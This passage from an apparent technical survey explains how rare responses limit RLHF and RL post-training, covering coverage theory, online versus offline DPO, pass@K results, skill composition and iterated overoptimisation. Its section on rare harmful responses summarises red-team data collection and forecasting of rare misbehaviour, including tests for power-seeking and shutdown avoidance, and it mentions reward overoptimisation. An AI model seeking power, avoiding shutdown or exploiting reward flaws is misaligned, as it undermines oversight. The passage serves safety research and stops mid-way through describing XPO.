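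β doesn't change how rare the answer is at the start. A learner that samples from the reference needs a million draws on average to meet it once, and about three million for a 95% chance. An RL run that samples 8 responses to each of 128 prompts per update takes about 980 updates to draw a million responses.

The same problem appears in the gradient. Suppose a policy chooses between a rare answer with reward 1 and a common answer with reward 0, and its only adjustable parameter, θ, is the log-odds of the rare answer. If the rare answer has probability p, the slope of the average reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p). This slope is ¼ when p is ½, and 250,000 times smaller when p is one in a million. Learning would therefore start extremely slowly even with the exact gradient. If the gradient is estimated from samples, it doesn't push the policy towards the rare answer until that answer is sampled.

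Sampling settings can also cut a rare response's probability to exactly zero, so more sampling won't produce it. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, and discards the rest. If the first token decides how a toast opens, and 999 toasts in 1,000 open with a definition, this setting never produces a toast that opens with a story.

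### Why fresh comparisons may not be enough

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that collecting new comparisons during training doesn't solve the problem by itself. Their theorem concerns online DPO, which in each round samples two responses from the current policy, gets a preference label, and refits the policy to all pairs so far. The labels in the proof follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

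The example has only two responses, with rewards of 1 and ½. The reference gives the better one with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). For any β below about 0.087, online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best value of the penalised objective for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

The proof depends on what happens before the better response first appears. Training starts from the reference, so both samples are almost always the worse response. When the two responses are identical, their log ratios cancel and the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy. Refitting may therefore return the reference, in which case the next pair is sampled from it too. Both samples in a round are the worse response with probability (1 − ε)², so the chance that the better response hasn't appeared after 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37%.

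A policy that always gave the better response would earn almost ½ more reward than the reference. Its KL penalty would be β · log(1/ε), which is exactly 1/8 for the ε that Xie and colleagues chose. At β = 0.01, the reference therefore falls short by about 3/8. The theorem gives a gap of 1/8, a conservative figure that holds for every β it covers.

The exponential is less worrying than it looks because the example uses a different reference for each β. At β = 0.05, the reference gives the better response 8% of the time, and the theorem covers only six rounds. The theorem doesn't apply when β is above 0.087. Only the waiting time of about 1/(2ε) rounds carries over to other cases. For the one-in-a-million answer at β = 0.05, the same argument gives 500,000 rounds with a shortfall of 0.31 if we treat all other answers as one.

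Finding the better response once may not be enough to show that it is better, either. With a reward gap of ½, it wins only 62% of its comparisons, so the first informative label has a 38% chance of being wrong.

The theorem assumes that the two responses have nothing in common, so the policy learns nothing about the better one from the worse one. But language models do generalise, so if people consistently prefer toasts with personal details, a policy might become more likely to open with a story before it has ever written such an opening. Xie and colleagues propose XPO, a version of online DPO with a bonus for exploration, rather than relying on generalisation.

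### Teaching a model the response first

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much the starting probability matters. The rewards came from automatic checks and, in one case, a language model judge, rather than from human preferences. In the first task, the model had to produce a particular film quotation. The researchers used SFT to make the quotation more likely in one copy of each model and to suppress it in another. RL then rewarded only responses that contained the exact quotation, with a penalty for length.

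| Model | Taught first | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Each cell shows how often the model produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before and after RL. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, never produced it before RL and never learned it, so its size did not make up for its lack of coverage.

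The second task was a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, about counting the integer solutions to an equation. Before RL, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 samples, and a copy taught the answer through SFT solved it in 26.6%. After RL that rewarded only the correct final answer, the unmodified model reached 10.2% and the taught copy 85.9%, while the suppressed copy stayed at 0%.

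Coverage can't fully explain the 10.2%. At 3.9%, a batch of 16 samples has a 47% chance of containing a correct answer, so correct answers should have appeared fairly often during training. Qwen2-7B started from a slightly lower probability on the quotation and learned it. One problem and 128 samples are also weak evidence, since 3.9% and 10.2% correspond to about 5 and 13 correct answers.

A more detailed reward greatly changed the result. Clay and colleagues had a language model judge give partial credit for five key steps of the solution. The unmodified model then reached 92.2%, slightly above the taught copy. The suppressed copy learned many of the intermediate steps but still never gave the right answer. For the film quotation, a reward for getting close to the exact wording raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward.

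Clay and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck comes from all-or-nothing rewards and isn't inherent in RL. That seems right for these tasks, but somebody had to know the solution to list its five steps. No such list exists for an open research problem, or for a kind of toast nobody has thought of.

Human preferences fall somewhere between the two rewards. People can pick the better of two mediocre toasts, and a reward model trained on their choices gives graded scores. A policy can follow those scores in small steps towards a kind of toast it hardly ever wrote at the start. This makes RLHF less likely to stall than training on pass/fail checks, but more likely to go wrong, because each step takes the policy further from the responses that people compared.

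### Long responses and partial credit

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that language models can need far fewer attempts to find a correct response when they get feedback on each part of it instead of only on the whole. Similarly, a four-digit combination lock can take 10,000 attempts if it opens only when every digit is right, but at most 40 if it clicks at each correct digit.

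In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response, which consists of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. Guessing at random succeeds with probability k^(−N). The model is linear, meaning that it learns weights on fixed features, and a number γ measures how clearly those features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. On prompts where the starting model gives the correct response with probability at least α, a variant of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − δ on average. The number of reward checks it needs is roughly

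(1/α + 1/δ) / γ²

leaving out logarithmic factors. With α = 1%, the first term is only 100. With α near k^(−N), it grows exponentially with the length of the response.

To bring the error over all prompts below 1%, training has to succeed on all but the worst-covered 1%. How much training this takes therefore depends on the 1st percentile of α across prompts, which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile. The likelihood quantile contains the same information as the coverage profile. When the target always gives the one correct response, Cov_M is the share of prompts on which α is at most 1/M.

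They also prove that better pretraining can't always avoid the barrier. In the worst case, a model trained on too few examples to reach error ε directly does no better than random guessing on at least a fraction ε of prompts. RL with a reward for the final result then needs exponentially many checks to close the gap. If a reward is available after every token, the number of checks grows with N · k instead of k^N.

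Their simulation used responses of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32. For four of the 32 prompt types, the starting model gave the correct response with probability below 10^(−12). RL then sampled about 4.1 million responses. Even if all of these had gone to those four types, the expected number of correct responses at the starting probability would have been less than 0.00001. The success rate on all four types stayed at zero with rewards for whole responses but improved with token-by-token rewards.

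These results describe the worst case, and real prompts are usually easier. A wedding toast has many good versions, so their combined probability is far higher than any single one's. A network that also changes its features may transfer more between prompts than a linear model can. But the theory explains why a long chain of reasoning with a reward only at the end is hard to discover, even if each step is fairly likely.

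### Does RL go beyond the starting model?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches language models anything new or only makes responses they already give more likely. Since a language model gives every response some probability, "new" has to mean a response that was previously too rare to find by sampling.

The best-known case that RL adds little is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with automatically checked answers. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on all the benchmarks as the number of attempts, K, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at K = 128.

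In one run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. After RL, more problems had accuracy near 100%, but more also had zero accuracy. On AIME 2024, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could solve.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The starting model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Reduced randomness explains only part of the gap. When they raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's, its pass@K improved slightly but remained below the starting model's.

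Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 during training raised pass@K a little. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although keeping the policy close to the reference might be expected to preserve the reference's variety.

Yue and colleagues also claim that the reasoning of RL-trained models already exists in the starting model's distribution. They found that the starting model assigned about as much probability per token to the RL-trained model's answers as to its own most typical answers. That analysis used 16 responses from each model to only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@K curves.

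Random rewards provide another kind of evidence because they carry no information about which answers are right. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its mathematics scores rose. The same training cut the GSM8K accuracy of Olmo 3's SFT model from 86% to about 32%. Their explanation is that repeated training on a few prompts strengthens whatever answers a model already favours, which helps only if those answers are mostly correct.

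*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) likewise found that RL beat SFT mainly on first-try accuracy, and that the two did about equally well when given more attempts.

The pass@K results come from models of up to 32 billion parameters and from RL runs of 2025 or earlier. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would overtake the starting model, so their curves don't establish a ceiling on what RL can do. Even on their account, RL is very useful, because a model that needs 200 attempts to solve a problem is of little help to somebody who can't check the answers.

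### Combining skills the model already has

The main evidence that RL can reach responses the reference almost never gives comes from tasks that combine several skills. Suppose a solution needs two independent steps, and the reference takes each with probability 1/1,000. It then produces the complete solution about once in a million samples. If RL on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 50%, the complete solution appears 25% of the time.

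*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Yuan and colleagues (2025). They first taught models individual functions such as f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine functions, and the ability transferred to new settings.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using expression structures they hadn't seen. They first learned structures that split the work evenly. They learned long, lopsided ones later, and some of those stayed unreliable.

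Two other projects had less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL improved individual mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but the models mostly failed on problems that required combining two of them. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of small algebra problems. When the SFT data included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When it included no chains, RL did not help, even though the model could solve each part separately.

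Qu's own experiment largely reconciles these results. It used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. SFT taught three small models to perform each operation almost perfectly. The SFT data also included a varying number of examples that combined the two. RL then rewarded only fully correct solutions to combined problems, as checked by a program. The table shows pass@64 on new combined problems before and after RL.

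| Combined examples in SFT | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| 300 | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

Although the two Qwen models knew both operations, RL had something to reinforce only after they were given a hundred examples of combining them. RL then raised pass@64 as well as first-try accuracy, so it did more than make the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find in 64 attempts.

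Gemma reached 50% without any combined examples, an apparent exception that Qu explained using the training logs. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as 6 correct solutions in 128,000 samples, or about one in 21,000. After RL, its first-try accuracy on the new problems averaged 47.6% over three runs.

So RL can extend the range of solutions a model finds in practice, but in these experiments it needed at least a few successes to start from. Yue and colleagues mostly studied problems that the starting model could already solve given enough attempts, which left little for RL to add. Qu's models are tiny and the operations are artificial, so the exact thresholds won't transfer to other tasks.

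The training prompts matter too. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds harder training problems by combining existing ones whose answers a program can check, and this improved pass@K at every model size tested. Training before RL also matters. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), first training a model on its own varied solutions raised average pass@64 after RL from 44.2% to 48.1%.

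None of these experiments used human preferences. In RLHF, a rare good answer is reinforced only if the policy samples it and the reward model scores it highly. A program that checks arithmetic will score the first correct solution properly, however unusual it is. But a reward model trained without any story toasts might give the first one a low score, and training would then make the policy less likely to produce another.

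### Rare harmful responses

Unwanted responses can also be too rare to appear in the comparisons. If a model gives dangerous instructions one time in a million, labelers will probably never see such a response and mark it down.

The harmful response's probability under the best policy depends on how well the reward model generalises. If the reward model scores the harmful response 1 point below ordinary ones, then at β = 0.1 the best policy makes it about 22,000 times rarer than in the reference. If the reward model scores it like any other response, the KL penalty keeps its probability at the reference's level of about one in a million.

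During RL, a response the policy never samples never receives a low reward. Its probability can still change, because updates on other responses change the same network. For example, learning to refuse one dangerous request may well make the model refuse similar ones. But this depends entirely on generalisation, which can also make bad responses more likely.

Rare bad responses also matter more than rare good ones. If a model never produces an unusually good toast, users still get an ordinary one. But if it gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, a service that handles a billion requests a day will give about 1,000 harmful answers in that time.

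Developers therefore look for prompts on which harmful responses are common enough to label. People write these red-team prompts, or other models generate them, to provoke bad behaviour. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early example. Crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from a model in conversation and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. Training then treated the other reply as preferred.

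Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million on ordinary prompts and 10% on red-team prompts. With two replies per prompt, 10,000 ordinary prompts yield an average of 0.02 pairs with one harmful and one harmless reply, while 10,000 red-team prompts yield 1,800. Prompts can also elicit harmful replies so reliably that both replies in a pair are unsafe, as was often the case in the Llama 2 safety data.

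Red-teaming changes which prompts people label, so it only helps with problems somebody thought to look for. A model may learn to refuse the requests in the dataset and still respond badly to other kinds of requests.

### Forecasting what testing misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how often a finished model will misbehave when it receives far more requests than its developers can test. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but nonzero even if every response seen so far was harmless.

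Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability among n queries grows predictably, with its negative logarithm shrinking roughly as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative logarithm has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 6.1 for 10,000 queries (a probability of about 0.2%) and 4.1 for 100,000 (about 1.7%). Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest test queries.

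They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 substances. For most of these tests, they computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. A developer who already has a response can measure its probability this way without sampling, however rare it is, but the result leaves out every other wording with the same meaning.

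They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

In a smaller test, the team sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a substance-specific keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would produce such a response more than half the time. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.05. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not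 match what a model does in open-ended use.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 39%.

The most useful product of such tests for RLHF may be the list of riskiest queries. A team could sample many responses to those queries and send labellers the harmful ones, which ordinary prompts would not have produced. The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, which fails if people adapt their requests to the model or use it for something new. Because Jones and colleagues measured finished models, their results don't show how much safety training reduced the probability of harmful responses that no labeller saw.

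## How much do new comparisons from the updated policy help?

The first round of RLHF can make a rare kind of response common, and people can then compare many more examples of it. If only one toast in a thousand opens with a story, a dataset the size of InstructGPT's will contain about one pair in which both toasts do. If training then raises the share to 10%, a second dataset of the same size will contain about 11,900 such pairs, enough to learn a good deal about what makes one story toast better than another.

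Online or iterated RLHF builds on this by repeatedly sampling responses from the current policy, getting labels for them, and updating the policy. Some teams refresh the responses at every training step and others every few weeks. People can provide the labels, but researchers often use a reward model or another language model instead, because asking people during training is slow and expensive.

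### An early test with human labels

Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop with human labels in 2019 and compared it with collecting all the labels in advance. In the offline version, labellers judged only the starting model's outputs. In the online version, they judged the policy's latest outputs throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. Both versions used the same number of labels. Labellers then compared the two finished policies:

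| Task | Labels | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive style | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper reports 71% for Reddit summaries in its introduction but 64% in its table of results. Labellers compared summaries of 1,024 posts, so either lead is too large to be labelling noise. Differences between training runs are a bigger worry, because repeating runs with human labels was expensive and a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

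The sentiment policy moved far from the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model was about 10, so its typical output was about 22,000 times as likely as before, yet the offline reward model evidently still scored such outputs accurately. The summarisation policy moved further, but distance may not fully explain why it needed fresh labels. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data. On these tasks, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000, and earlier research had found that pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a few labelled examples.

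Judging summaries is harder, partly because they have to be accurate. Only 6 of 30 Reddit summaries from the starting model were accurate. At that rate, both summaries in a pair would be accurate about 4% of the time, so the offline reward model had few chances to learn which of two accurate summaries is better. The policy trained against that reward model often wrote inaccurate summaries. After online training, most summaries were accurate, so labellers who judged the later outputs would often have compared two accurate summaries.

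### How one round improves the next

Kim and colleagues prove that the loop can improve its own data, which they call the coverage improvement principle. They study policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x,y))

where φ again lists a response's features and θ their weights. Let r be the distance between the current weights and those of the best policy, and let R be the largest distance possible at the start. C(r) is the worst coverage coefficient, measured on features, of any policy within distance r of the best one. At distance zero it is 1, because the best policy covers itself perfectly. At larger distances it can grow as fast as e^(2r).

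In each round, the learner samples n pairs from the current policy, gets labels, and fits DPO to that batch. If the true rewards are bounded, the distance after the round is at most about

R · √(C(r)/n)

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the features. So a large enough first batch brings the policy closer to the best one, where C is smaller. The same number of comparisons then gives a more accurate estimate, which brings the policy closer still. With R = 5, C(r) = e^(2r) and 100,000 comparisons per round, the formula gives:

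| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 109 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.019 |

If all the comparisons came from the initial policy, the coefficient would stay at 22,026. Reaching a distance of 0.019 would then take about 1.6 billion comparisons instead of 300,000.

Any method that learns only from the initial policy's pairs, including offline DPO, can need on the order of C/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the best weights, where C now means C(R). Kim and colleagues summarise the on-policy total as C · ln(1/ε). Their full result is the larger of C · ln(R/ε) and R²/ε². The second term is there because even a policy with perfect coverage needs many labels to average out the randomness in individual choices. It is the larger term when ε is very small, but unlike the offline total, it is not multiplied by C.

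The first batch must still be about as large as C. With 20,000 comparisons per round, the formula gives a distance of 5.2 after the first round, which is no better than the start, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Sampling from the updated policy doesn't remove this requirement, which is why Xie and colleagues could construct cases where online DPO stalls. Kim and colleagues avoid it with a sampler that chooses some responses deliberately.

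Under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage improves, the batches can shrink quickly once the policy has moved, followed by a final large batch to estimate the weights precisely. A team with a fixed labelling budget might therefore use more of it in the first and last rounds than in between.

The theorem assumes that the features are known and fixed, that they vary in every direction under the best policy, and that some choice of weights produces that policy. A language model's features change during training, so the numbers in the example are not a forecast. The theorem also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the labeller has a consistent bias, the loop converges on the labeller's biased preferences, and better coverage only speeds up that convergence.

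### Results with language models

In experiments with language models, fresh responses usually help, but how much depends heavily on who labels them. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small PaLM 2 model with online DPO. At each step, a larger PaLM 2 model chose between two responses from the current policy. Human raters preferred the online policy's Reddit summaries to those from offline DPO in 64% of comparisons, preferred the offline summaries in 8%, and rated the rest as ties. However, the offline policy learned from human labels and the online policy from AI labels, so fresh responses weren't the only difference between them.

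Fresh responses didn't make up for poor labels from smaller annotators. According to an AI judge, the online policy beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the largest annotator, 47% with a medium-sized one, and 36% with one the same size as the policy. All three online policies easily beat the SFT model.

Guo and colleagues also tried labelling the fresh responses with a fixed reward model. The policy trained on these labels won less than 30% of comparisons with one trained on labels taken directly from the large PaLM 2 model. The reward model may have become less reliable as the policy moved away from the reward model's training data, but it may also have been less accurate than PaLM 2 from the start.

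Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by keeping the labeller the same and changing only how often the responses were refreshed. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An existing reward model labelled the chat responses, and a program checked the maths answers. Even the offline version used the starting model's own responses.

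| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | not reported | 58.9% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Refreshing every 10 updates worked almost as well as refreshing at every update, and for maths every 100 was enough. Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 5 points in maths and 30 in chat. GPT-4 judged the chat responses, so some of the chat gain may reflect preferences it shares with the reward model. Scores were lower with GPT-4o as the judge, but online DPO still led by 22 points.

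Kim and colleagues also tested their theory with reward models as labellers. On Reddit summaries, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO stopped improving after one pass over the first round's data and then got worse. For general chat, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which started with an AlpacaEval win rate of 32.0%. Offline DPO raised this to 41.3% after three passes over its data, while on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in its three rounds. Both methods scored about the same on tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning.

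These results fit the theory but don't confirm its explanation. Each new round brought new labels as well as new responses, so in the summarisation test the on-policy learner saw five times as many labelled pairs. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the coverage coefficient of any of these language models.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, give a more direct reason to think coverage matters. They compared training methods on simple simulated problems and on language models, varying how likely the best responses were under the reference policy. Sampling from the current policy helped most when those responses were unlikely. When the reference policy already produced them often, offline training could do well. This may be another reason why Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task needed no fresh labels in 2019,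 since their starting model had trained on novels, where cheerful sentences are common.

### Is better coverage the reason?

Fresh responses can help even when nobody provides new preferences. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies on four public preference datasets with the IPO loss. The offline version used the comparisons directly, while the online version used them to train a preference model, which then labelled responses from the current policy. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally did better when evaluated with a separate "gold" model. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat.

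Tang and colleagues tested several possible causes and concluded that neither the wider coverage of the online data nor the quality of the offline responses could convincingly explain the gap. Larger policies didn't close it either. Offline training did improve when the responses came from a distribution close to the starting policy. The offline policies were better than the online ones at picking the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses.

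Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask how this is possible. A reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and labelling new responses with it doesn't add any. They prove that, regardless of coverage, RL with a reward model and direct training on the preferences end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training is perfect.

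One experiment compared online and offline DPO on Reddit summaries, starting both from the same SFT model and the same human comparisons. The online version drew 25 responses to each prompt from the policy, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. It led the offline version by 10 to 12 points, and the lead barely changed with the size of the dataset.

Their explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and RL then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than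 the rewards implied by DPO, although both started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same data.

The theory predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. When summaries had only two words, another round of online DPO improved the offline policy by at most about one point. It didn't help when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one.

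The two-word test can't distinguish this explanation from coverage, because a model can also cover good two-word summaries much more easily than good long ones. The ROUGE-L test is more convincing. More offline training raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve, but a reward model can't reliably score a summary against a human-written one it has never seen. Relabelling seems to help only when the reward model has learned something that carries over to new responses.

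Swamy and colleagues accept that poor coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. They point out that DPO doesn't match online methods even with the KL penalty that Song and colleagues added. One of their experiments suggests that the source of the responses matters too. When they replaced the original mixture of responses with samples from the SFT model, labelled by GPT-4o, the first round of online DPO did no better than offline DPO, but a round that sampled from the trained offline policy still helped.

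Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear where the labels came from:

| Experiment | Offline labels | Labels on newer responses | New information about preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | People | People | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | People | A larger language model | Yes, from a different judge |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | A reward model | The same reward model | Yes |
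| Kim and colleagues | A reward model | The same reward model | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | An existing dataset | A model trained on that dataset | No |
| Swamy and colleagues | People | A model trained on those labels | No |

The coverage improvement theorem requires new information in every round, so it can't explain the last two rows. Swamy and colleagues' explanation can, but their argument that relabelling adds no information doesn't apply when people judge the new responses. If nobody has compared two story toasts, a reward model can only guess which is better, so a labeller's judgment adds information. Of these experiments, only the one from 2019 measured what new human labels add, and it used a 774-million-parameter model.

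### Overoptimisation from round to round

New comparisons should also reduce reward overoptimisation, because they include responses that the reward model has been overrating. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in place of people. The team trained much smaller reward models on those labels and used PPO to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy against them.

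Overoptimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true score of policies restarted from the SFT model stayed above zero even at high KL, however the team combined the preference data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, although the algorithm in Kim and colleagues' theorem fits each update to the latest batch alone. By the fourth round, the combined dataset was four times as large as a single batch. Its size seems to have mattered more than its mixture, since an equal mix of all rounds the size of one batch did only slightly better than the latest batch. They didn't test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the SFT model, which would have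 shown how much the newer responses contributed.

The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, early mistakes persisted, and the average true score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and its own starting point gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

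However, restarting from the SFT model loses coverage gained in the first round. If that round made story toasts common, the labels from the second round will show which ones people like. But the restarted policy again gives story toasts one time in a thousand, so it has to find them a second time, though with a better reward model to guide it.

The KL penalty can also weaken over successive rounds. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the reward factors multiply, so K rounds at strength β have the same best policy as one round at β/K. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million answer with a reward advantage of 1, two rounds at β = 0.1 raise its probability under the best policy from 2.2% to 99.8%. This makes rare good answers easier to reach, but it boosts overrated answers just as strongly.

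Kim and colleagues saw signs of this with REBEL, a method that moves its reference in this way. REBEL's AlpacaEval win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the moving reference was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The differences are small but in the direction the formula predicts.

More rounds of comparisons can't correct a mistake that the labellers keep making. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, labellers kept rewarding summaries copied from the source. The share of summaries that began with the source's first three words rose from 1.3% to 28.3% for Reddit posts and from 10.4% to 77.6% for news articles. The online setup made quality control harder, and nobody caught the problem in time to penalise it.

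### What each round costs

Continuous collection was also hard to run. Labelling, reward-model training and RL depended on one another, so a bug in any of them could break the whole run. By the time the labelling company identified an unreliable worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and training the reward model and then finishing the policy's training before collecting the next batch.

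Lanchantin and colleagues' results support collecting new comparisons in batches, but their batches were much more frequent than human labelling usually allows. Their chat runs lasted up to 1,500 updates, so a new batch every 10 updates means up to 150 batches. Llama 3 had six rounds of human comparisons. The experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain with so few rounds.

The number of labels needed is another obstacle. Guo and colleagues found that a visible change in the policy's behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 comparisons. At $2 to $5 per human comparison, that would cost between $0.5 million and $1.3 million.

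Some teams therefore generate responses from their own model only once. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes the compromise of sampling one batch before training and mixing it with existing comparisons from other models. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, built about 21,000 pairs this way. It sampled several attempts at each task from the SFT model, scored them automatically instead of using human labels, and paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring. A single batch keeps the comparisons close to what the starting model writes, but it provides no labels for responses that become common only later in training.

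## Can deliberate exploration find what the reference misses?

Deliberate exploration steers sampling towards responses whose quality is still uncertain, instead of waiting for the policy to produce them by chance. In theory, it can make the number of labels needed independent of how rare the best response is under the reference policy. But the algorithm still has to generate enough responses to find a good one, and exploration can't generally avoid that computation. In tests on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the gains over online DPO are mostly a few points.

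### Treating uncertain responses as good

Most of these methods rely on optimism, a principle from reinforcement learning. The learner acts as if uncertain responses had the highest rewards consistent with the comparisons so far. Trying such a response either finds an improvement or produces new labels that lower its estimated reward. Pessimistic methods such as χPO do the opposite because they learn from a fixed dataset, where no new label will correct an overestimate.

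XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, builds optimism into online DPO. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample a response y from the current policy and a response ỹ from the reference policy, both to the same prompt.
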